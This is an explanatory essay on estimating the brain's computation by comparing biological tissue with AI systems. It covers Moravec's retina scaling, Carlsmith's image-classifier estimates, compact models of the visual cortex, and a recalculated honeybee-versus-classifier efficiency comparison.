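Moravec applied the method to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do similar work. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998) describes it as having about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through three kinds of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one patch of the image,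 signaling either a difference in brightness across the patch, which indicates an edge, or a change in brightness over time, which indicates motion.

In Moravec's experience, a robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. He allowed ten detections per second, because people can't tell separate images apart at higher rates, although they still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. The total for the retina is:

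1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec treated this as the whole of the retina's work, so s and h are both 1. The only remaining choice is how to measure the retina's fraction of the brain. Carlsmith compares several ways of doing it:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
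| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |

Even the ratio of the brain's mass to the retina's is uncertain, because Moravec put the retina at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. The ratio of their neurons depends on whether the count includes the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's neurons.

### Volume or neurons

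In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 1e13 operations per second for the brain. In the 1990s he used the same figure for the retina but scaled by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14.

Sandberg objected to this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that volumes aren't comparable when the tissues have different structures and work under different constraints. The retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts, which make the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's 1e14 might be 10 to 100 times too small. But his ratio implies that 1e14 is 10 to 100 times too large,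 because multiplying Moravec's retina estimate of 1e9 by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1e12 to 1e13.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. This argument is about the resources neurons require, and energy use is a more direct measure than volume of the resources needed to run them. Scaling by energy gives 4e12, 25 times lower than the figure Moravec was defending.

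He also conceded that the retina might not be typical. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, it may have evolved to do more computation for its size than other tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so its evolution was less constrained and may have produced better designs, which would make his estimate too low.

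The retina differs from the cortex in other ways that could matter. It probably changes less with experience, its cells have fewer connections, and its signals travel mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. The difference in learning, which Carlsmith considers especially important, suggests that estimates based on the retina may be too low. Still, several retina researchers were fairly sympathetic to scaling up. Markus Meister, one of these researchers, did not consider the retina particularly simple compared with other circuits, and noted that it probably has a hundred different cell types.

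### Networks that predict retinal spikes

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates the path of a moving object, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Carlsmith therefore looked for newer models of the retina and chose two neural networks that researchers had trained on recordings from ganglion cells.

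Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) recorded from salamander retinas and trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, to predict the responses. For natural scenes, its predictions correlated with the recordings at more than 0.7. The retina's own reliability was 0.8, so there was little room for improvement on those scenes.

The network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of a cell's activity. Most of this is spent on the first layer, which many cells can share, so the computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells the network covers. A typical experiment has about ten cells, which gives 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. With 2,500 cells, the total rises only to 2.24e10 FLOP/s, or about 1e7 per cell. Carlsmith used the figure for 2,500 cells, though he had no firm basis for choosing that number, and got 1e13 FLOP/s for a retina with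 a million ganglion cells. The figure for ten cells would have given 2e15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate cells with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. It captured about 80% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in a cell's response that depends on the stimulus rather than noise. Carlsmith estimated that the network uses about 1e5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or 1e8 FLOP/s. He assumed that every ganglion cell needs its own copy of the network, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. This may be too high, since Batty and colleagues shared one network among cells.

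Scaling up the salamander network by the same brain-to-retina ratios as before gives 1e16 to 1e19 FLOP/s for the human brain, and scaling up the primate network gives 1e17 to 1e20. These ranges are 10,000 and 100,000 times higher than Moravec's, respectively.

Much of the gap arises because predicting spikes is harder than detecting edges and motion. Moravec's program has to produce ten answers a second, while the primate network has to predict a cell's spikes at each of about 1,200 steps per second. This accounts for a factor of 120. The remaining factor of about 1,000 arises because the network uses 1e5 FLOP per step, compared with 100 calculations per detection for Moravec's program.

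Moravec knew that his figure depended on this choice. The figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he thought was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that representing each neuron separately would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot".

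If the goal is to perform the brain's tasks, a program doesn't have to reproduce every retinal spike, so Moravec's target is more appropriate for the estimate. His list of functions is incomplete, but Carlsmith would be surprised if the missing ones multiplied the computation required by 10,000 or more. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 also suggests that the retinal networks use more computation than necessary. At ten images a second, it uses about half as many FLOP/s as the salamander network, even though it processes a much larger image, identifies the object in it, and probably detects edges in the process.

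The networks could also be too small. They were trained on a narrow range of black-and-white scenes, and neither adapts to changing light. They may miss correlations between cells. Nobody knows how accurate a model of the retina must be for the rest of the visual system to work normally with it. Carlsmith takes the two networks as weak evidence that the brain's tasks need more than 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of his mechanistic range.

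Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina is between Moravec's and those of the networks. He counted at least one multiplication for each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses, 12 times a second, which comes to about 1e10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up by the number of synapses gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the brain.

### An image classifier and the visual cortex

A second group of estimates uses the visual cortex, which processes the signals that leave the retina. An area called V1 handles an early stage, and V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) handle later ones. Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that image classifiers might do a job comparable to that of part of the visual cortex.

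Some of the evidence for the comparison comes from inside the classifiers. Their early layers contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons in V1 do, and other units respond to curves and colours, as neurons in V4 do. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues used a network trained to categorise objects to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys, and it explained about half of the explainable variance in both V4 and IT. Other researchers used a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire faster than natural images did.

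One explanation is that only a few efficient ways to recognise objects exist, and evolution and training both find them. Kording warned that a good statistical fit can have a trivial cause. He pointed out that a single obvious fact about a computer might explain half the variance in the activity of its transistors.

Carlsmith based his calculation on the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label about 95% of the time when it can offer five from a list of 1,000. At least one person scored 94.9% on the same test. People can recognise about ten images a second, though they take much longer to choose among the labels. EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second.

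The region's fraction of the brain is less certain. A 1995 estimate put human V1 at about 3e8 neurons, but newer counts in chimpanzees suggest the number could be ten times higher. Carlsmith uses 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons for V1 and 1% to 10% for the whole visual cortex. He suspects 10% is too high, because it would be more than half of the neurons in the cortex.

### How much of the region the task uses

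Recordings from monkeys give a rough idea of the task share. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena and colleagues (2019) explain that older models of V1 work well for simple patterns such as stripes but fail on natural images. They tested neural networks instead, using their recordings from 307 V1 neurons.

In about half of these V1 neurons, the image accounted for more than 15% of the variance in spiking, and the average across that half was about 28%. A network trained to classify images explained 51.6% of this image-driven variance. If we assume the network explains none of the variance in the other neurons, it explains about 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7% of the variance in V1.

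This percentage measures how well the classifier predicts the neurons' activity, not how much of their work goes into naming objects. A neuron that detects edges can serve many tasks besides classification. Cadena and colleagues also trained a three-layer network directly on the recordings, with no classification task, and it explained 49.8% of the explainable variance, almost as much as the classifier.

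Carlsmith had not explored this approach in much depth, and the shares he chose are mostly lower. His smallest is 1% of V1, his middle value is 1% of the visual cortex, and his largest is 10% of the visual cortex.

### What it would take to match people

EfficientNet-B2 matches people on ImageNet's photographs and labels, but people recognise objects in a much wider range of conditions. The human-level factor is meant to account for this difference.

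Resolution is the easiest part to adjust for. A typical classifier takes a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Computation grows roughly in proportion to input size, so matching the optic nerve would take about seven times as many FLOP, which Carlsmith rounds to 10.

People also know many more than 1,000 categories. One estimate, which its author considered generous, is 30,000 kinds of object, and people know about 5,000 faces on average. They also recognise particular things, such as their own mug. Recognising more categories might not take much more computation, because the brain could use the same edges, curves and textures to identify them all.

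The computation needed to match people's robustness is much harder to estimate. Small changes to an image, some of them invisible to people, can make a classifier give an absurd answer. Classifiers' performance also drops by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows everyday objects in less predictable ways. BiT-L, a network from 2020 that uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, included the right label among its five guesses for 80% of ObjectNet's images. Carlsmith therefore uses 100 as his middle value for the human-level factor. His highest value is 1,000, which allows for another tenfold increase that he says he pulled "out of thin air".

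In a 2018 experiment that showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds, networks were over 5% more accurate than people on ordinary images. People generally did better than the networks when the experimenters altered the images.

Carlsmith combined these assumptions into three cases:

| Case | Share of the region | Share of the whole brain | Human-level factor | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
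| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

In the middle case, for example, a fully human-level classifier needs 1e10 × 100 = 1e12 FLOP/s. If it does the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e16 if it does the work of a ten-thousandth.

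The highest result is 30,000 times the lowest. Varying the human-level factor changes the result by a factor of 100, and varying the assumed share of the brain changes it by a factor of about 300. Every case uses the same figure for the compute needed to run EfficientNet-B2, which is the most accurately known number in the calculation, so measuring it more precisely would barely narrow the range.

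Carlsmith calls his values for the two uncertain terms "very made-up", but he still finds weak evidence here that his mechanistic range is not far too low. His reason is that to get much above 1e17 FLOP/s, one has to assume that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of V1.

The starting figure for computation could also be lower. One chip maker estimates that 50% to 98% of a network's multiplications are wasted on ordinary hardware because one of the numbers is zero. Skipping them would cut the computation by a factor of 2 to 50. It would also make the comparison with the mechanistic method fairer, since that method counts no computation for a synapse that receives no spike.

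Other visual tasks take more compute. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Using it in the middle case without changing anything else would raise the result to between 3e17 and 3e18. But a system that also locates objects does more of what the visual cortex does, so the task share should rise too, though it is unclear by how much.

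A classifier that matched people on unfamiliar photographs would remove the need to guess the human-level factor, because the computation it used per second would replace the formula's entire numerator. The share of the brain that does the same work would still be a guess, and it contributes about three times as much to the spread of the estimate as the human-level factor does.

### A larger classifier compared with V1

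*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a much larger classifier called CoAtNet-7. It has 2.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image, 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. The post's author assumed that it does all the work of V1, which has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons:

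(86e9 ÷ 280e6) × 2.6e12 FLOP × 10 images per second = 8e15 FLOP/s

The post's estimate falls within the range of Carlsmith's middle case, but only because two differences nearly cancel. CoAtNet-7 needs 26 times as many FLOP/s as the human-level classifier in that case, while the post assigns it a share of the brain 3 to 33 times larger than Carlsmith's. With Carlsmith's middle task share, CoAtNet-7 would give about 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Scaling by volume instead of neuron count would lower the post's estimate to 2.6e15 FLOP/s, because V1 has about 1% of the brain's volume but only 0.3% of its neurons.

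The post also estimates the computation used for learning, by spreading the computation used to train CoAtNet-7 over 18 years of life and scaling up in the same way. It gives 5e16 FLOP/s, but this doesn't follow from the inputs. Eighteen years is about 5.7e8 seconds, so 2e23 FLOP of training comes to 3.5e14 FLOP/s. Multiplying by the same ratio of neurons gives about 1.1e17 FLOP/s, about twice the published figure. Using 1e23 FLOP of training instead would have given roughly 5e16 FLOP/s.

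The corrected figure is for a computer that takes a whole childhood to train a set of networks like CoAtNet-7. It doesn't show how much computation a child's brain needs to learn, because a child learns from different data and probably by a different method.

After collecting most of the numbers, the author decided that the main assumption was wrong, because V1 does more than classify still images. The missing functions include combining the views from successive eye movements and following motion. The author also cites resolution, because the eye has 120 million rods, its most numerous light-sensitive cells, while CoAtNet-7 takes in about a quarter of a million pixels. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the retina compresses its input and V1 receives signals that have come through about a million optic nerve fibres. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains nearly 800,000 numbers,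 which is close to the number of fibres.

### Speech, translation and sound

The method also works with tasks other than vision. Carlsmith lists two estimates from 2019 by the engineer Eric Drexler and one from 2005 by Kurzweil, none of which he checked in detail:

| Estimate | Task and system | FLOP/s for the task | Share of the brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Speech recognition, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 1e9 | More than 0.1% | 1e12 |
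| Drexler | Translating one sentence per second, Google's neural translation system | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Kurzweil | Locating sounds, a simulation by Lloyd Watts | 1e11 | 0.1% | 1e14 |

All three treat the artificial system as already human-level, so h is 1. Drexler relied on reports that Deep Speech 2 could match or exceed human accuracy in transcribing English and Mandarin, and that Google's translation system approached human quality. If either system fell short in noisy rooms or on difficult texts, the estimate based on it would have to rise. With the human-level factor of 100 that Carlsmith used for images, the speech estimate would be 1e14.

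The first and third estimates assign about the same fraction of the brain to systems that differ by a factor of 100 in the computation they use. Watts tried to simulate regions of the human auditory system, while Baidu's engineers only needed correct transcripts. The tasks are different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the pattern in the retina, where imitating the biology took far more computation than producing a useful output.

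### Smaller models of visual neurons

Recent work on the visual cortex suggests that the networks used to predict neurons' responses have often been much larger than necessary. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, alternated between recording from V4 in macaques and training a network on the results. The final network had 60 million parameters and predicted the responses well. They then compressed it into models that were about as accurate with only about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer. They also made models of V1 and IT much smaller.

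Smaller networks have done well in other studies too. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, networks with only four convolutional layers predicted activity in the mouse visual cortex at least as well as much deeper ones. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, compressed versions of an image classifier predicted brain scans of several human visual areas better than the full version did. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses a compact model of macaque V4 trained on the predictions of a larger one. The compact model predicts the average activity of patches 90 micrometres wide, which is easier than predicting the activity of single neurons.

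These results weaken the case for the highest estimates based on the retina. A thousandfold cut in the computation of the retinal networks would lower the range from 1e16–1e20 to 1e13–1e17, the same as Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Spieler and colleagues reduced the computation for a simulated cortical neuron by about that much. But Cowley and colleagues compressed models of cortical neurons, and their figure of 5,000 refers to parameters. A convolutional network uses each parameter at many positions in the image, so its FLOP may fall by a different factor.

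The compact models have little bearing on the estimates based on EfficientNet-B2 and CoAtNet-7. A model that predicts the responses of one V4 neuron doesn't identify the object in the picture, so its size isn't evidence of how much computation it takes to recognise objects as well as people do.

A model of the mouse visual cortex shows how far a shared network can reduce the computation needed per neuron. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice as they watched natural videos. They then froze the network's core, which does most of the visual processing, and fitted the other parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the model predicted responses as well as networks trained on more than an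 hour of that mouse's data alone. It also outperformed those networks on kinds of stimulus that were absent from its training, such as moving dots.

Adding a neuron to this model requires only its position in the visual field and 512 weights that combine features from the core. Each added neuron takes about 5,000 FLOP per video frame, or roughly 1e5 FLOP/s at 30 frames per second. That is a hundredth of what Carlsmith allowed for each ganglion cell with the salamander network, but it excludes the core's computation. The total computation per neuron depends on how many neurons can share one core, which is the same unknown that made the retinal estimates so uncertain. The mouse model also predicts activity at a much coarser timescale than the primate retinal network, which is an easier task.

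Wang and colleagues found that most of the improvement in accuracy came from more data rather than from changes to the network's design. Earlier networks may therefore have failed to predict much of the activity in V1 because they were trained on too few recordings. If so, their errors are poor evidence that modeling the visual cortex takes a larger network.

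## Comparing a honeybee and an image classifier on one task

Carlsmith had to guess how far an image classifier falls short of people. With a small animal, researchers can replace this guess with a measurement by giving the animal a test much like a machine-learning benchmark and comparing the scores. Eleni Shor tried this with honeybees in 2021 as an intern at Open Philanthropy, and published the work on the forum LessWrong under the username guicost.

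Shor estimated the compute of the bee's brain independently of the classifier, by counting neurons and synapses, and then compared the two. The result is an efficiency ratio, which is the compute a brain probably uses on a task divided by the compute a model uses on it. Her central estimate was that a bee's brain uses about 1,000 times as much compute as the classifier to sort one picture.

Shor was checking a claim by Ajeya Cotra, who was forecasting when AI would transform the world. Cotra had argued that vision models were about as capable as bees and used a similar amount of compute. Shor expected bees to need less compute, and the result led her to expect transformative AI slightly sooner.

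### Why few-shot classification

In few-shot classification, a system sorts new images into categories after seeing a few examples of each. A "five-way one-shot" test has five categories and one labelled example of each.

Shor wanted a task relevant to whether AI could do important work. A system that learns new tasks efficiently could have large effects by learning whatever work is useful. Few-shot classification is a small test of that ability.

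Evolved knowledge complicates the choice of task. If evolution has prepared an animal for a task, a good score may reflect built-in knowledge rather than learning. If evolution has not prepared it at all, the brain may do the task very inefficiently, as ours does with arithmetic. Shor thought that sorting photographs fell between these extremes for a bee, but she called this debatable. She also admitted that the theoretical case for the task was "not very strong" and that she chose it mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and AI systems on it.

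Other experiments had shown that bees can detect symmetry in abstract shapes, recognise human faces, and tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. Shor chose the experiment whose pictures most resembled those in machine-learning benchmarks.

### The bees' test

Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published that experiment in 2004. Their maze had three chambers. A sample picture, printed on a disk 18 centimetres across, hung at the back of the first, and the bee flew through a hole in it to reach the second. From there it could see through a transparent film into the third, where four more pictures hung on the back wall. Each had a tube in its centre, but only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar water. The experimenters recorded which tube the bee landed on first.

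The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes, with four pictures in each category. During training, the bees saw only one picture from each, and the correct choice was always the picture identical to the sample. Every ten minutes the experimenters changed the sample and shuffled the four choices, so a bee could not succeed by returning to the same place. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the matching picture 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. They matched identical pictures equally well in two sets they had never seen.

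The experimenters then tested the bees on a harder task without training them for it. The sample was still one of the familiar pictures, but the correct choice was now a different picture from the same category. The bees were again right about 60% of the time. They also succeeded with grey versions of the pictures, so they were not relying only on colour. When all the pictures were identical, they chose at random, which rules out the smell of the sugar water as a cue.

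In a separate test, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they were grouping pictures they could distinguish. Zhang and colleagues did not establish which features the bees used to group the pictures. Every landscape had blue sky above a horizon and green or brown bush below, and the circular flowers were roughly symmetrical. A few simple cues like these might be enough to sort all 16 pictures.

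Shor counts the task as one-shot because the bee sees one sample of the category before it chooses. This is a loose use of the term, since the bees may have learned during the tests. The sugar water stayed in place so that they would keep visiting, and each bee made about 28 visits in one set of tests. The experimenters tried to prevent this learning by limiting each test to ten minutes and returning to the original training between tests.

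Shor estimates that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels and that each picture on the far wall covered only about 20 by 20 pixels. She thinks this low resolution explains why the bees were right only 60% of the time even when they just had to find an identical picture. If so, eyesight limited their scores more than their ability to learn did.

### The classifier's test

For the model, Shor chose a benchmark called CIFAR-FS because its pictures are also small, at 32 by 32 pixels. It has 100 categories, with 600 pictures in each. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, trained a system on 80 of the categories and tested it on the other 20. In each test, the system received one labelled picture from each of five new categories and then sorted other pictures among them. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 20% for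 random guessing.

The system uses a 12-layer convolutional network, ResNet-12, to convert each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. A linear classifier then uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories, and classifies each new picture by where it falls relative to those boundaries.

The bees had four options and the model had five, so Shor converted the bees' 60% score to its five-option equivalent. She modelled a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, all with the same error rate, and got about 55%. A cruder method gives 57%. It assumes that the bees knew the correct picture on 47% of visits and guessed on the rest, which would give them 60% with four options.

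The model was therefore more accurate, but it was tested on different pictures. Shor thought the bees' pictures were a little harder because the two kinds of flower look alike. Running the model on the bees' pictures would have removed this uncertainty, but she did not do this.

### Shor's two calculations

For the bee, Shor assumed that its neurons work like human ones and used values from the middle of Carlsmith's ranges. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses:

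Transmission: 1e9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP/s

Firing: 1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s

The total is 1.3e10 FLOP/s. Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that are important for learning and contain about a third of the bee's neurons. This leaves about 4e9 FLOP/s. She guessed that a choice takes five seconds:

4e9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2e10 FLOP per choice

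For the model, she did not know how to count the operations from the published description, so she extrapolated from ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers that uses about 5e8 FLOP on a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. She assumed that compute is proportional to the number of layers and the number of pixels:

5e8 FLOP × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² = 2.7e7 FLOP per picture

Her post mistakenly has 122 instead of 112, but this makes little difference to its result of 2e7. Dividing 2e10 by 2e7 gives the ratio of 1,000.

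### Recounting the classifier's operations

The extrapolation from ResNet-18 causes a much larger error. Lee and colleagues give the number of filters in every layer, which is enough to count the operations directly. Their network has four blocks of three layers. Each filter takes in a 3 by 3 patch of every feature map from the previous layer, and repeats this at every position on a grid. The number of multiplications in a layer is therefore 9 × incoming feature maps × filters × grid positions, and each multiplication comes with an addition. The grid's width and height halve after each block.

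| Block | Grid | Filters per layer | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 7.7e7 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 1.4e8 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 1.5e8 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 1.5e8 |

The total is 5.1e8 multiplications and as many additions, or about 1.0e9 FLOP per picture. Neither Shor nor Lee and colleagues published this count. It omits the shortcuts that carry each block's input past its layers, which would add less than 2%. The total is about 50 times Shor's figure, which reduces the efficiency ratio from 1,000 to about 20.

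Her figure was too low mainly because ResNet-18 cuts the number of positions in the image to a sixteenth before most of its layers run, while ResNet-12 runs its first three layers at full resolution. The published figure for ResNet-18 also appears to count a multiplication and the following addition as one operation, which accounts for a factor of two.

The ratio also depends on how many pictures the network has to process. Shor counted only the new picture, because the network had already processed the examples. But a bee sees a sample and four choices on each visit, and a network doing the same task would have to process all five pictures. This takes 5e9 FLOP and lowers the ratio to about 4. If the bee remembers the pictures from earlier visits, counting all five each time overstates the network's compute, because the network could store its results too. In the tests by Lee and colleagues,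 each set of five examples was used to classify 75 new pictures, so processing the examples added only about 7% to the compute per answer.

Fitting the linear classifier should take little arithmetic, because with five examples and five categories it requires finding only 25 numbers. In timings on larger pictures, the system was 30% to 50% slower with this classifier than with the simplest alternative. A slowdown of that size would not change the ratio much.

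### Matching the bees' accuracy

ResNet-12 is more accurate than the bees, so a smaller network might be a fairer match. Shor chose ResNet-12 because it had the lowest score on an online leaderboard, but Lee and colleagues list several weaker systems in their results. One of them, a four-layer network with 64 filters per layer, scored 55.5%, almost exactly Shor's estimate for the bees. Counting its operations in the same way gives 2.8e7 FLOP per picture, for a ratio of about 700. Shor's original figure is therefore nearly right for this smaller network, though not for ResNet-12.

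An even smaller network, with 32 filters per layer, scored 58.9%. It uses about 8e6 FLOP per picture, plus extra computation to readjust all its layers to the examples in each new task.

ResNet-12 uses 36 times as much compute as the four-layer network with 64 filters, but its size explains only part of its advantage. On a similar benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that ResNet-12 did no better than the four-layer network unless they used techniques to keep it from fitting its training pictures too closely. The same compute per picture can therefore produce very different scores, depending on the training method.

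A commenter on Shor's post pointed out that engineers can often cut the compute needed to run a trained network by a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy, by using lower-precision arithmetic and removing weights close to zero. For ResNet-12, that would raise the ratio from 20 to 200.

Newer vision systems use far more compute. *Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) used 164 tasks, such as identifying species from photographs, to test networks that also convert pictures into features for a simple classifier. One family of these networks uses from 4.5e10 to more than 7e11 FLOP per picture. This is 2 to 35 times Shor's estimate for a bee's choice, although the networks process much larger pictures and do harder tasks. Anyone who compared a bee with one of these networks would conclude that bees are more efficient than AI.

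### Checking the bee's figure

The five-second figure is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how long the bees took to choose. Their ten-minute tests included about two visits from each of about ten bees, or one visit every 30 seconds. Shor reduced this to five seconds, "somewhat arbitrarily", to exclude the gaps between visits and the time spent flying through the maze.

Timings from a simpler task help to check Shor's guess. MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, trained 20 honeybees to associate coloured disks with sugar water or bitter quinine, then filmed them as they hovered in front of each disk. According to Macquarie University's *Bees make decisions better and faster than we do*, the bees took 0.6 seconds on average to decide when they were confident and 1.4 seconds when they were unsure. A bee in the maze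 had four pictures to compare with the sample, and four decisions of 1.4 seconds each would take 5.6 seconds, so Shor's guess is plausible. If the whole choice took only 1.4 seconds, the ratio for ResNet-12 would fall from 20 to about 5.

Her choice of brain region is harder to defend. The optic lobes process signals from the eyes before the mushroom bodies receive them. Most of the classifier's computation goes into similar processing, which extracts features from the picture, so the optic lobes belong in the comparison. Counting the whole brain, which includes them, would triple the bee's compute and raise the ratio for ResNet-12 to about 60.

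The task might also use only a small part of the mushroom bodies. Shor notes that Carlsmith's assumptions for people imply that classifying images uses 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex. Applying the same percentages to the mushroom bodies would give ratios between 0.06 and 2 for ResNet-12. Rohin Shah, who writes about AI alignment, suggested dividing Shor's ratio by about 50 because a bee does much more than classify images.

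The count of the brain's operations is even less certain. Carlsmith's ranges imply between 2e8 and 1.1e12 FLOP/s for a bee's brain. Shor also left out the computation for learning, which Carlsmith's method includes. She used human firing rates, but small animals tend to perceive faster changes than large ones, so their synapses may receive more spikes. Ten times as many spikes would triple her estimate for the whole brain.

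The table shows how these changes affect the ratio. Unless noted, each row assumes five seconds per choice and counts only the mushroom bodies, which make up a third of the brain.

| Assumptions | Bee's FLOP per choice | Model's FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's original figures | 2e10 | 2e7 | 1,000 |
| ResNet-12 recounted, one picture | 2e10 | 1e9 | 20 |
| ResNet-12, five pictures | 2e10 | 5e9 | 4 |
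| ResNet-12, bee takes 1.4 seconds | 6e9 | 1e9 | 5 |
| ResNet-12, whole bee brain | 6e10 | 1e9 | 60 |
| ResNet-12, lowest bee count | 3e8 | 1e9 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-12, highest bee count | 2e12 | 1e9 | 1,800 |
| Four-layer network, one picture | 2e10 | 2.8e7 | 700 |
| Four-layer network, five pictures | 2e10 | 1.4e8 | 140 |

The last row is probably the closest match, because the network is about as accurate as the bees and processes as many pictures as a bee sees on one visit. But the uncertainty in the bee count alone changes any of these ratios by a factor of more than 5,000, so Shor's figures cannot show whether the bee or the classifier uses less computation.

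### Training and experience

All these ratios count only the compute used to run a system that can already do the task. Another commenter on Shor's post objected that most of a model's compute goes into training, and Lee and colleagues give enough detail to estimate this roughly. The version of their system that scored 72.8% trained on 21,000 practice tasks with 55 pictures each, which required about 1.2 million forward passes. Adjusting the weights brings the total compute to two or three times that of the forward passes alone, so training took about 2e15 to 4e15 FLOP.

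At 2e10 FLOP per visit, a bee's 80 rewarded training visits took about 1.6e12 FLOP, more than 1,000 times less than the network's training. This makes the bee look far more efficient, but evolution had already shaped its visual system, while the network began with no knowledge of pictures. The hive had one exit into the building with the maze and another to the outdoors, so some of the bees had probably also seen real flowers and landscapes, and may have learned from them. Counting everything a bee's brain did over three days of training gives about 3e15 FLOP, roughly the same as for the network, although the bee spent most of that time on other things.

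Shor suspects that a bee's learning during its lifetime is more like a language model such as GPT-3 picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt than like a network being trained. If so, evolution corresponds to training, and the bee's 80 visits are part of the computation needed to run the system. None of the ratios in the table includes these visits.

The bees also learned from far fewer examples, training on four pictures while the network trained on 48,000. The network practised exactly the kind of test it would face, whereas the bees practised only matching identical pictures and still went on to match pictures by category. Shor found this more impressive than anything the model did, though she noted that bees might have more relevant background knowledge.

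Comparing only compute ignores the difference in the number of training examples, which can matter more. Stevens and colleagues found that giving a vision system ten times as many labelled examples consistently improved its accuracy more than using a network with ten times the compute. Some of the classifier's apparent efficiency may therefore come from training on many more pictures.

### Wrong landings

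The classifier always gives the answer it rates highest, but a bee may recognise the correct picture and land somewhere else. Shah suggested that bees might be able to classify pictures with 90% accuracy and still go to the right place only 60% of the time.

The colour experiment gives this idea some support. MaBouDi and colleagues recorded every landing and every time a bee inspected a disk and flew away. Even when one colour had always held sugar water and the other quinine, the bees often rejected the sugar colour but seldom landed on the quinine colour. This may be a sensible habit, because landing exposes a bee to spiders and mantids, while passing over a good flower does it little harm. Zhang and colleagues recorded only landings, so if a bee in their maze inspected the correct picture and then landed on another, they would have counted a classification error.

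The bees also took longer to accept colours that had been paired sometimes with sugar water and sometimes with quinine. In the maze, each picture was correct on some visits and wrong on others, which may have made the bees similarly hesitant. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the bees were simply returning to the last picture that had rewarded them, and found no such preference.

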